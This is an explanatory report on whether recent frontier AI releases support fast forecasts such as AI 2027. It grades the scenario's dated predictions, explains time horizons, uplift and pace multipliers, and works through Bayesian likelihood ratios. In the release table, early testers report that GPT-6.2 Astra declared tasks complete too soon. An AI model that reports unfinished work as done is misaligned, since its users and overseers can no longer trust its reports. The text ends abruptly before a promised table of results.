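# Do recent frontier AI releases show that progress is following a fast scenario?

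## What is a fast scenario, and what are new models compared with?

A fast scenario is a forecast, with dates, that artificial intelligence (AI) will automate AI research within a few years and that progress will then speed up sharply. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. It tells a story that begins with clumsy software assistants in mid-2025 and ends with machines far beyond human ability. Since then, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have continued to release frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Some observers take a strong release as proof that the forecast is coming true, while others take a weak one as proof that it has failed.

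In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the AI 2027 scenario's authors, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, an acceleration "5 months ahead" of the scenario. A day earlier, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) had also put real progress several months ahead of it. Both drew on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A year before, Kokotajlo had said that events were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

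### What happens in AI 2027

The scenario appeared on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text for a general audience. The scenario is based on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

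In mid-2025 OpenBrain and its competitors sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents can order a burrito or make substantial changes to code, but they are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. By early 2026 coding agents help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. In March 2027 the company has a fast, cheap AI that outperforms its best human programmers. By September it has one that is better than any human at AI research. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, follows within months.

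Faster coding alone does not produce the explosion. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coding AI, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Researchers still need computing power to run experiments, and someone still has to choose which ones to run, a skill known as research taste. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later and more careful version of the same reasoning, therefore splits the path into the automation of coding, the automation of research taste, and a last stage in which AI improves itself without human help. In that last stage, progress keeps accelerating without more computing power only if the AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and in the group's simulations it sometimes does not.

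### The most likely year and the median year

The title has misled many readers. When the scenario came out, 2027 was its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Kokotajlo's had slipped to 2028 during the writing, and his co-authors' ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

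The mode and median differ when a distribution has a long tail on one side. Forecasts of when a milestone will be reached have such a tail, because the milestone can't be reached before today but could be delayed for decades. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Year the milestone arrives | Chance | Chance it has arrived by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
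| 2027 | 16% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 12% | 46% |
| 2030 | 10% | 56% |
| 2031 | 8% | 64% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% (4% a year) | 80% |
| After 2035, or never | 20% | – |

The most likely single year is 2027, which makes it the mode, while the median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think there is an 84% chance that it is wrong. Arrival by the end of 2027 is in the fastest fifth of outcomes, which is what Alexander's phrase means.

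If the milestone slipped to 2029, that would therefore not refute our imaginary forecaster's view, and if the world kept exact pace with a 2027 story, she should be surprised at how fast it was moving. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and other newspapers had compared the old modal year with a newer median-style forecast, which makes any change of mind look larger than it was.

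The specific events in a scenario should be judged separately from its speed. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to turn out true, but specific ones are more useful to think with, even when a particular one is improbable. If a predicted model theft or presidential order never happens, that is therefore little evidence about whether AI will automate AI research.

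### The rival hypotheses

The main alternative to a fast scenario is trend continuation, the hypothesis that capabilities keep improving at their established rate with no self-reinforcing speed-up. This hypothesis still predicts rapid progress. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) calculated that if the length of programming task AI can handle keeps doubling every six or seven months, AI will be able to handle tasks that take a person a 40-hour week in 2027, and month-long tasks in 2028.

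There are two kinds of slower scenario. In one, progress itself slows because the supply of chips, energy, investment or trained people cannot keep growing as it has. In the other, called slow diffusion, test scores keep rising but useful work changes much less. In a review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, pointed out that people who expect AI to match humans late don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They may just trust benchmarks less. Epoch called this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AI that matches humans is decades away. A record benchmark score therefore does little to settle a disagreement like theirs.

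Nor does it do much to separate the fast scenario from trend continuation, at least in the early years. The authors of AI 2027 got their picture of 2025 and 2026 largely by extending straight lines: more computing power, better algorithms, higher benchmark scores. Their story leaves the trend only as AI begins to speed up AI research, and arithmetic shows how faint the departure is at first. The scenario attributes about half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half:

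overall speed = ½ × (speed of algorithmic progress) + ½ × 1

In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, so overall progress runs at 1.25 times the normal rate. After ten months the company has made twelve and a half months' worth of progress, which puts its newest model about ten weeks ahead of the old trend. An outside observer could easily attribute that gap to a lucky training run or an early launch. By June 2027 the algorithmic speed-up is tenfold, and the scenario puts overall progress at about five times the normal rate. A year's progress then takes less than two and a half months, a change that would be obvious without statistical analysis.

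A steeper curve would not establish that AI has been helping to build AI. The AI Futures Project allows that the task-length measure could bend upwards without that help. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have no finite limit on this scale, so the curve has to shoot up at some point.

### Five terms

*Time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model several times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee,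 using METR's later figures, puts it at 3 hours. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The number measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is new to the project, more like a freelancer than an experienced employee. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

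The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, is Epoch AI's single score for a model, built statistically from many benchmarks. Because it combines easy tests with hard ones, it can still distinguish models when a single test no longer can. For example, on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, but by Lee's account every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%, too close together to rank. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, converts the model's gain in ECI over Claude Opus 4.6 into about 2.86 doublings of time horizon. Starting from 12 hours, that gives 12 × 2^2.86, or roughly 87 hours. The conversion assumes that the relationship between ECI and time horizon holds well beyond the range in which METR can check it. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI,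 which includes private benchmarks and unreleased models.

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a specified kind of work. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, noted that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he estimated that the uplift from coding agents to a researcher's total output was more than two. Overall progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

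A leading company has an *Automated Coder*, or AC, if it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Even a company whose AI writes most of its code doesn't have an AC if it would rather keep the engineers. The scenario itself used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that lets the company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would need to run 3,000 agents, each doing in an hour what takes its best engineer 30 hours.

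A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) is an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. Suppose a company has twenty promising experiments but only enough chips to run two. An AI that can program all twenty perfectly but needs a person to pick the right two may well be an AC, but it is not yet a SAR.

### The releases and their first reception

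People often form first impressions of a model before anyone has measured it carefully. METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model, often longer, and skips some. In the meantime, people have the company's own announcement, early testers' anecdotes and the mood left by the previous release. That mood was gloomy in early 2025. In February, the month GPT-4.5 was released, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast back a year and said that a "pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text.

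By September 2026, executives were suggesting that OpenAI's new model could mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals human abilities across the board, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company did not officially call the model AGI, but that its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Ten weeks later, OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented as a frontier model for the hardest projects. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found early testers complaining about it. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

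| Model | Release | How observers first read it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | A sign that sheer size was bringing smaller gains |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | A disappointment to many who had expected a leap, despite a record time horizon |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Faster progress, after METR put its horizon near 4 hours 49 minutes; doubters noted that only 14 test tasks lay between one and four hours |
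| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Acceleration, with a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier; Lee pointed to the margin of error, 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | More than eight months of progress in two, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | The possible arrival of AGI, on the word of OpenAI's executives |
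| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | One more data point in a quarrel already under way: it came out four days after METR's report on Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Impressive benchmark results, but early testers, according to Keverenge, reported unproductive loops, confusing responses and a habit of declaring tasks complete too soon |

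## How have the dated predictions fared?

AI 2027 contains dozens of dated predictions, and its authors have graded them twice. In February 2026 they found that the things they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. In August they raised the estimate to 70–90%. Several predictions for the end of 2026 are now coming due, with mixed results. The leading company's revenue is ahead of the scenario and its valuation is behind, but nobody has good measurements for the two predictions most directly relevant to AI research.

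### How the grading works

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method for checking and updating a forecast. A forecaster writes a detailed, concrete trajectory, waits a while, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving relative to the trajectory and shifts the remaining dates to match. This relative speed is the pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted.

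SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an AI has to fix real problems in open-source software, gives a simple example. The best score was 72% at the start. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best score actually achieved by then was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. The multiplier is the gain achieved divided by the gain predicted:

(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.19

On this test, progress ran at about a fifth of the predicted speed. The result depends heavily on which scores count. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, gives the same model 80% because it counts scores from runs where a model makes many parallel attempts at each problem. That would raise the multiplier to 8 ÷ 13, or 0.62, but a fair comparison would also need a starting score measured the same way.

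The scenario begins in April 2025 and places the "takeoff", the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence, during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after the start. At 65% of the scenario's speed, 21 months become 32 and 33 become 51, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project calculated the same dates, then adjusted them because it expects the growth of computing power and of the research workforce to slow. With that adjustment, its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

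### The February 2026 grading

The 65% average depends on how the predictions are combined. When the graders averaged within each category and then across categories, they got between 58% and 66%. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

Most of the difference comes from computing power, which accounted for 7 of the 15 predictions and was mostly on pace. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% for the overall mean to reach 75%. The graders preferred the lower figure because they are mainly uncertain about what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capabilities directly. The choice is reasonable, but it lowers the result by more than ten percentage points.

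Time horizons grew either on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which version of the forecast curve is used. The graph that the group shared in April 2025 contained an error and rose faster than its model implied. METR's measurements of the 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the original one. The graders also had to adjust for METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks and revised many earlier estimates.

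The financial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current sales projected over a full year) reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario's leading company reached that level in June.

The grade for uplift is poor partly because AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the starting point. After publishing the scenario, it came to believe that AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had thought, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thought uplift was 1.2 and would rise to 1.4, then learned that it had been 1.05 and had risen to 1.2. Uplift grew by 0.15, three-quarters of the predicted gain, but a comparison with the original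 starting point shows no growth. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project said that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. The prediction was still wrong, because uplift was lower than the scenario assumed.

The graders judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. AI agents appeared in 2025, struggled to find a wide audience, and became useful to programmers first. Two descriptions of the industry were wrong. The scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the graders estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. The scenario also suggested that companies would keep their best coding agents to themselves for longer than they did. A reader pointed out that companies seemed to be releasing these agents within about a month, and the group agreed.

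Some of these successes deserve little credit. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the passage on how companies train models to follow a written list of principles was already true when it was published. A reader of the forum copy pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned (that it reliably has the goals its makers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

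### The August 2026 regrading

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They thought the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up very well.

In the scenario's section on mid-2026, the Chinese government starts to take AI seriously, merges the work of its leading companies and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The forecasters saw no sign of this. But they thought the scenario was about right on the gap between American and Chinese models. It had predicted six months, and an analysis based on the ECI gave about four.

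Security was also behind the scenario. By mid-2026 the fictional OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. The forecasters did not think OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level, partly because neither was yet secure against current AI agents.

The largest error was in public salience, or how much attention ordinary people pay to AI. The scenario predicted a rise, but the survey its authors had chosen as their measure showed none. They felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. One reader thought this too generous, since people who work on AI mostly hear from others who are interested in it. Another objection is that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of pace. One of the forecasters agreed and noted that leaving it out would have given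 earlier dates.

The move from 65% to 70–90% partly reflects a change in which predictions were graded, so it can't be read as a measured acceleration. The forecasters had dropped the predictions that had expired, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, the SWE-bench score, had a multiplier of 0.19, and removing such a low number raises the average even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. They also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which may have had the opposite effect.

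### Predictions for the end of 2026

In February the AI Futures Project listed the figures it would watch for the rest of the year. Their values in early December were as follows.

| Quantity | Predicted for the end of 2026 | Latest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | About $67 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) | Ahead |
| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | About $2 trillion (Anthropic, November) | Behind |
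| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times | Indirect estimates only | Disputed |
| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | Predicted value lies beyond METR's reliable range | Unresolved |

The revenue prediction has come true early. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026), and four such quarters would total $67 billion. OpenAI alone would not have met the target. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) implies an annual rate of $40 billion for the same quarter, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had not grown for two months.

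Anthropic's valuation is likely to fall short of $2.5 trillion. Its shares began trading on November 19, opening at $111.50 according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If the $2 trillion corresponds to that price, the shares would have to reach about $139 for the company to be worth $2.5 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed the first day at just over $97, or about $1.7 trillion on the same assumption. By December 2 they were back at $112.71, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). These totals depend on which shares are counted. Before the sale, Singh (2026) showed in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the company's prospectus supported either figure.

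The research speed-up matters far more to the scenario, and the evidence for it is much weaker. The prediction is that AI will make software research as a whole 1.9 times as fast, but most available estimates cover something narrower. Lifland and colleagues listed several in August. A METR study of programmers found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic staff's estimates averaged 4. Kokotajlo's estimate for coding was 2. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement the group respects, privately put the speed-up of all AI research labour at 1.7.

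Even Greenblatt's figure can't be compared directly with the prediction, because faster researchers still have to share the same chips. The August estimates therefore still put actual progress behind the scenario, but in November several of the same forecasters put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of it. Because the assessment changed that much in three months, mostly due to better access to one company, the prediction is a weak basis for confidence in either direction.

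The time-horizon prediction has a different problem, because there are two versions of it. The model behind the original scenario implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. The group's newer model, set to follow AI 2027's dates, implied about a working year (2,000 hours), which is roughly 17 times as long. A reader of the February grading asked which one was the prediction.

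In February 2026, the best 80% horizon on record was about an hour, for Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching even the lower figure of 120 hours by the end of December would take almost seven doublings in ten months, or about one every six weeks. METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### Outside scorekeepers

Others have also checked the scenario, and they mostly disagree about how to describe the same facts. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August had come true by the end of September or soon after, "late by weeks, not months". One was that an AI would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on a revised version of the test in late September, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% in early October.

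A reader pointed out that the forecast was only a few months old when it fell due, so a delay of one month in five was proportionally long. The assessor accepted a slowdown of about 25%, which would move events that the scenario places in January 2027 to around June, and considered this a small slip. Other readers disputed whether the test scores were comparable and calculated a slowdown of a third or more. They thought the whole trajectory might stretch to 2029 or beyond.

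An early online tracker had claimed "100% accuracy" for the scenario by the summer of 2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) objected that the tracker had reached this score by counting weak items. A later, more systematic tracker follows 53 predictions. In the spring of 2026, its author classed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind and 13 as "emerging", while 9 could not yet be tested. The 27 that were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track make up 51% of all the predictions and 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. Neither percentage reflects how important the successful predictions were.

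In the scenario, dangerous abilities follow from very strong general ones. In a later comment on *Checking in on AI-2027*, the tracker's author wrote that in reality, worries about hacking, security at AI companies and government contracts had become concrete while several headline capabilities were still late or ambiguous. The capabilities listed as late were the most central to the forecast: scores on a test of AI research engineering, and a clean public demonstration that AI makes research go 1.5 times as fast.

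The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a second fast scenario, the essay *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China. In March 2026, Jamie Harris had Claude check the essay's main claims. The resulting evaluation, *How did Leo do* (2026), named revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate at the time of the evaluation was $60 billion.

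That verdict was soon outdated, because Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue was about $107 billion in the third quarter. If the prediction covers the industry as a whole, it came true at most a few months late.

A separate scorecard, which its author described in the comments on *How did Leo do*, rated three of the essay's predictions as on track: rising capabilities, progress in computing power and algorithms, and capital spending. It graded one as wrong, because Aschenbrenner had expected openly available models to fade, but the best Chinese ones were three to six months behind the frontier. The predictions of AGI by 2027 and a government-run AI project were unresolved, and it was too early to judge the claims about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

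The two forecasts have done well and badly in similar areas. Both were good at extending trends in spending, computing power and revenue. Both also expected China's government to treat AI as a race, but the AI 2027 forecasters in August and readers of Harris's evaluation found little sign of this. Both became famous for predicting that AI will take over AI research and that progress will then speed up sharply, which is among the predictions nobody can grade yet.

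### Was 2025 the easy part?

This last point is the basis of the most serious objection to all such gradings. One reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* wrote that the predictions for 2025 were not radical, and that even a firm sceptic would hardly have expected them to be much further off. Another said that his own technical expectations departed from the scenario only at the start of 2027, when the fictional company's model, Agent-2, "closes the loop", so that human researchers are still useful to the process but no longer necessary. He regarded that as a jump and everything before it as ordinary extrapolation.

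Accurate predictions for 2025 are therefore only weak evidence for the fast scenario over trend continuation, though they are evidence against a stall in progress.

Some evidence suggests that the early predictions were harder than they look in hindsight. In a survey of forecasts made for 2025, respondents expected a best SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by December. The actual figure was 81%, so their forecast was too high, as was AI 2027's. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while AI 2027 was nearly exact. Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of capability gains. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a time-horizon forecast, made in mid-January for the whole year, that already looked too conservative in early March. It is hard to tell how much credit AI 2027 should get for being roughly right,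 because there is no slow scenario with equally specific numbers to compare it with.

Lifland replied in the same discussion that the comparison is still useful, because the scenario was the team's best guess at the path the world would take if AGI came that early. A large departure from that path would have been informative. The February grading also concedes much of the objection, predicting that even at the end of 2026 it would be difficult to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

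### Were the graders too kind to themselves?

The authors chose which predictions to make, which measures to use and how to combine them, so they could easily have been lenient, but in the numerical grading they mostly were not. They published 65% when a defensible average would have given 84%, and they used the lower SWE-bench score. They also compared uplift with their original, mistaken starting point, which made their forecast look worse.

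The descriptive grades are more subjective, since verdicts such as "seems correct" depend heavily on the grader's judgment. A reader also found an apparent inconsistency. The April 2025 graph appeared to give Agent-1, the scenario's model of late 2025, an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. No model had a time horizon that long in February 2026, yet the authors graded most of the passages describing Agent-1 as accurate. A model can resemble the fictional one in its habits and side effects without matching its ability, but in that case the accurate descriptions are weak evidence about the speed of progress.

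Outsiders have not consistently graded the predictions more harshly than the AI 2027 team has. *Checking in on AI-2027* was more favourable than the team's own grading four months later, and the 53-item tracker's author considered the two broadly in agreement. The numbers look honest enough. The larger problem is that they average things as different as share prices and test scores, and such an average has no obvious meaning.

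### Why a pace of 75% cannot simply be carried forward

In August Kokotajlo summarized the new grading as 75% of the scenario's pace. He and his colleagues calculated that the first Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if that pace continued, and in early 2028 at 60%. The calculation assumes that every event in the scenario still happens, in the same order and with the same relative spacing, but more slowly.

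Several readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* gave a reason to expect some slowness. A story built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step will tend to run too fast, because steps can overrun by much more than they can finish early. If each of five steps most often takes two months but takes three on average, the story will last ten months and the reality, on average, fifteen. This gives a pace of 0.67, even though the author was right about the most likely length of every step. Lifland replied that the team had not worked in quite this way, since it also adjusted the story to make the whole plausible. To the extent that the argument applies, the later steps should run late as well.

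But the later steps also depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up algorithmic progress, and a weak loop is hard to see at the beginning. The scenario attributes half of progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of a weak loop. Suppose computing power grows exactly as predicted, but AI adds only half as much to the speed of algorithmic progress as the scenario says.

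| | Early 2026 | June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic speed in the scenario | 1.5 | 10 |
| Overall speed in the scenario | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| Algorithmic speed with half the added benefit | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| Overall speed with half the added benefit | 1.125 | 3.25 |
| Pace multiplier | 0.90 | 0.59 |

An observer in early 2026 would measure a pace of 90% and might reasonably expect the scenario's events to come a few months late. By June 2027 the same weakness would have cut the pace to 59%. If the loop never closed and the algorithmic speed-up stayed at 1.5, the pace in June 2027 would be 1.25 ÷ 5.5, or 23%, and the scenario's later events might not happen at all. The early pace can also understate later progress. If events are late only because uplift started lower than the authors believed, and uplift is growing faster than they expected, the multiplier will rise and could pass 1.

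The effect of a delay in the loop also depends on trends outside it. In the scenario, AI begins to do research while computing power is still growing very fast. If it begins two years later, after investment has slowed, it will have less new hardware. This is why the AI Futures Project's February adjustment pushed the takeoff back further than simple division did.

The forecasters gave the grading little weight. Kokotajlo moved his forecast forward by one month because of it and otherwise relied on the group's model. His resulting median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, assuming companies go as fast as the technology allows. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, though all three used the same grades.

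## How far should one release move the odds?

Forecasters who accept the same grades can still reasonably disagree about dates, because what people should believe after seeing new evidence depends partly on what they believed before. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, separates the two parts:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, so probabilities of 20% and 80% give odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

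A release supports the fast scenario only to the extent that it was more likely under that scenario than under its rivals, however impressive the model is. If a model this good by this date had a 90% chance under both the fast scenario and trend continuation, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A less impressive result that had a 30% chance under the fast scenario and a 10% chance under trend continuation would triple the odds in favor of the fast scenario.

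How far a release should move the odds also depends on which rival hypothesis people compare with the fast scenario. In the invented example below, an observer considers three hypotheses and then sees a strong release.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a strong release | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scenario | 20% | 80% | 28% |
| Trend continuation | 50% | 70% | 61% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 20% | 11% |

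The fast scenario has gained eight points, almost all of them from the slowdown scenario. It has barely gained on trend continuation, since the ratio between those two is 80 ÷ 70, or 1.14. It is fair to call this release strong evidence for the fast scenario over a slowdown, but not over trend continuation.

### From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6

The jump from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example. Lee gives a 50% time horizon of about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

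If horizons double every four months, the six months in between contain 1.5 doublings, and the predicted horizon is 3 × 2^1.5, or about 8.5 hours. If they double every seven months, METR's original long-run estimate, that period contains 0.86 doublings, and the predicted horizon is about 5.4 hours. The measured horizon is two doublings above GPT-5's, which exceeds the first prediction by 0.5 doublings and the second by 1.14.

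Both predictions were too low, so the comparison turns on how much less likely the larger miss is. Horizons grow by multiplication, so a natural assumption is that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance. The chance of a miss of *d* doublings is then proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of an error. Dividing one chance by the other gives:

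likelihood ratio = e^((1.14² − 0.50²) ÷ 2σ²)

The 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.72 doublings. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.95 doublings and the likelihood ratio is about 1.8.

That calculation treats the interval as symmetric, but the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.4. The upper limit is loose because METR has few tasks that are too hard for the model. Since both hypotheses put the true value below 12 hours, there is a case for using only the lower half of the interval. The distance from 5 to 12 hours is 1.26 doublings, or 1.96 standard deviations, which makes σ 0.64 and the ratio about 3.6. Rounding also affects the result. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the lower limit as 5.3 hours, which would raise the ratio to 4.3.

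Both figures are too high, because they assume that GPT-5's horizon was exactly 3 hours. In January METR put it at 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480. That interval is about two doublings wide, which adds an error of 0.52 doublings at the starting point. Models also scatter around any trend for reasons unrelated to its slope. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that this scatter is half a doubling for each model.

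| Sources of error included | Ratio, symmetric interval | Ratio, lower half only |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus measurement of GPT-5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| The same, plus scatter between models | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The second row overcorrects a little. A lead researcher on METR's time-horizon paper points out that models' results are correlated, so comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. If the test overstates both models' abilities equally, the error cancels. But people singled out Opus 4.6 because its score was high, and that selection inflates the ratio.

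The 12-hour estimate is also less certain than the calculation assumes. An estimate below 6.8 hours, the midpoint of the two predictions on a logarithmic scale, would have favoured the slower trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried a range of defensible alternatives, most of which lowered the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks gave 7 hours 11 minutes, which makes the ratio 1.06 on the wider error range. Also correcting for noise in the task lengths gave 5 hours 20 minutes and a ratio of about 0.8, which is mild evidence for the seven-month trend. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. The ratio would be 1.2 at eight hours and 3 at 20 hours.

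The time-horizon estimate in hours leaves out some of the evidence. Planned Obsolescence notes that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 METR software tasks that are longer than eight hours. That result is hard to attribute to a quirk of curve-fitting, though the lengths of many of those tasks are guesses.

For an observer choosing between the two doubling times, the results are as follows.

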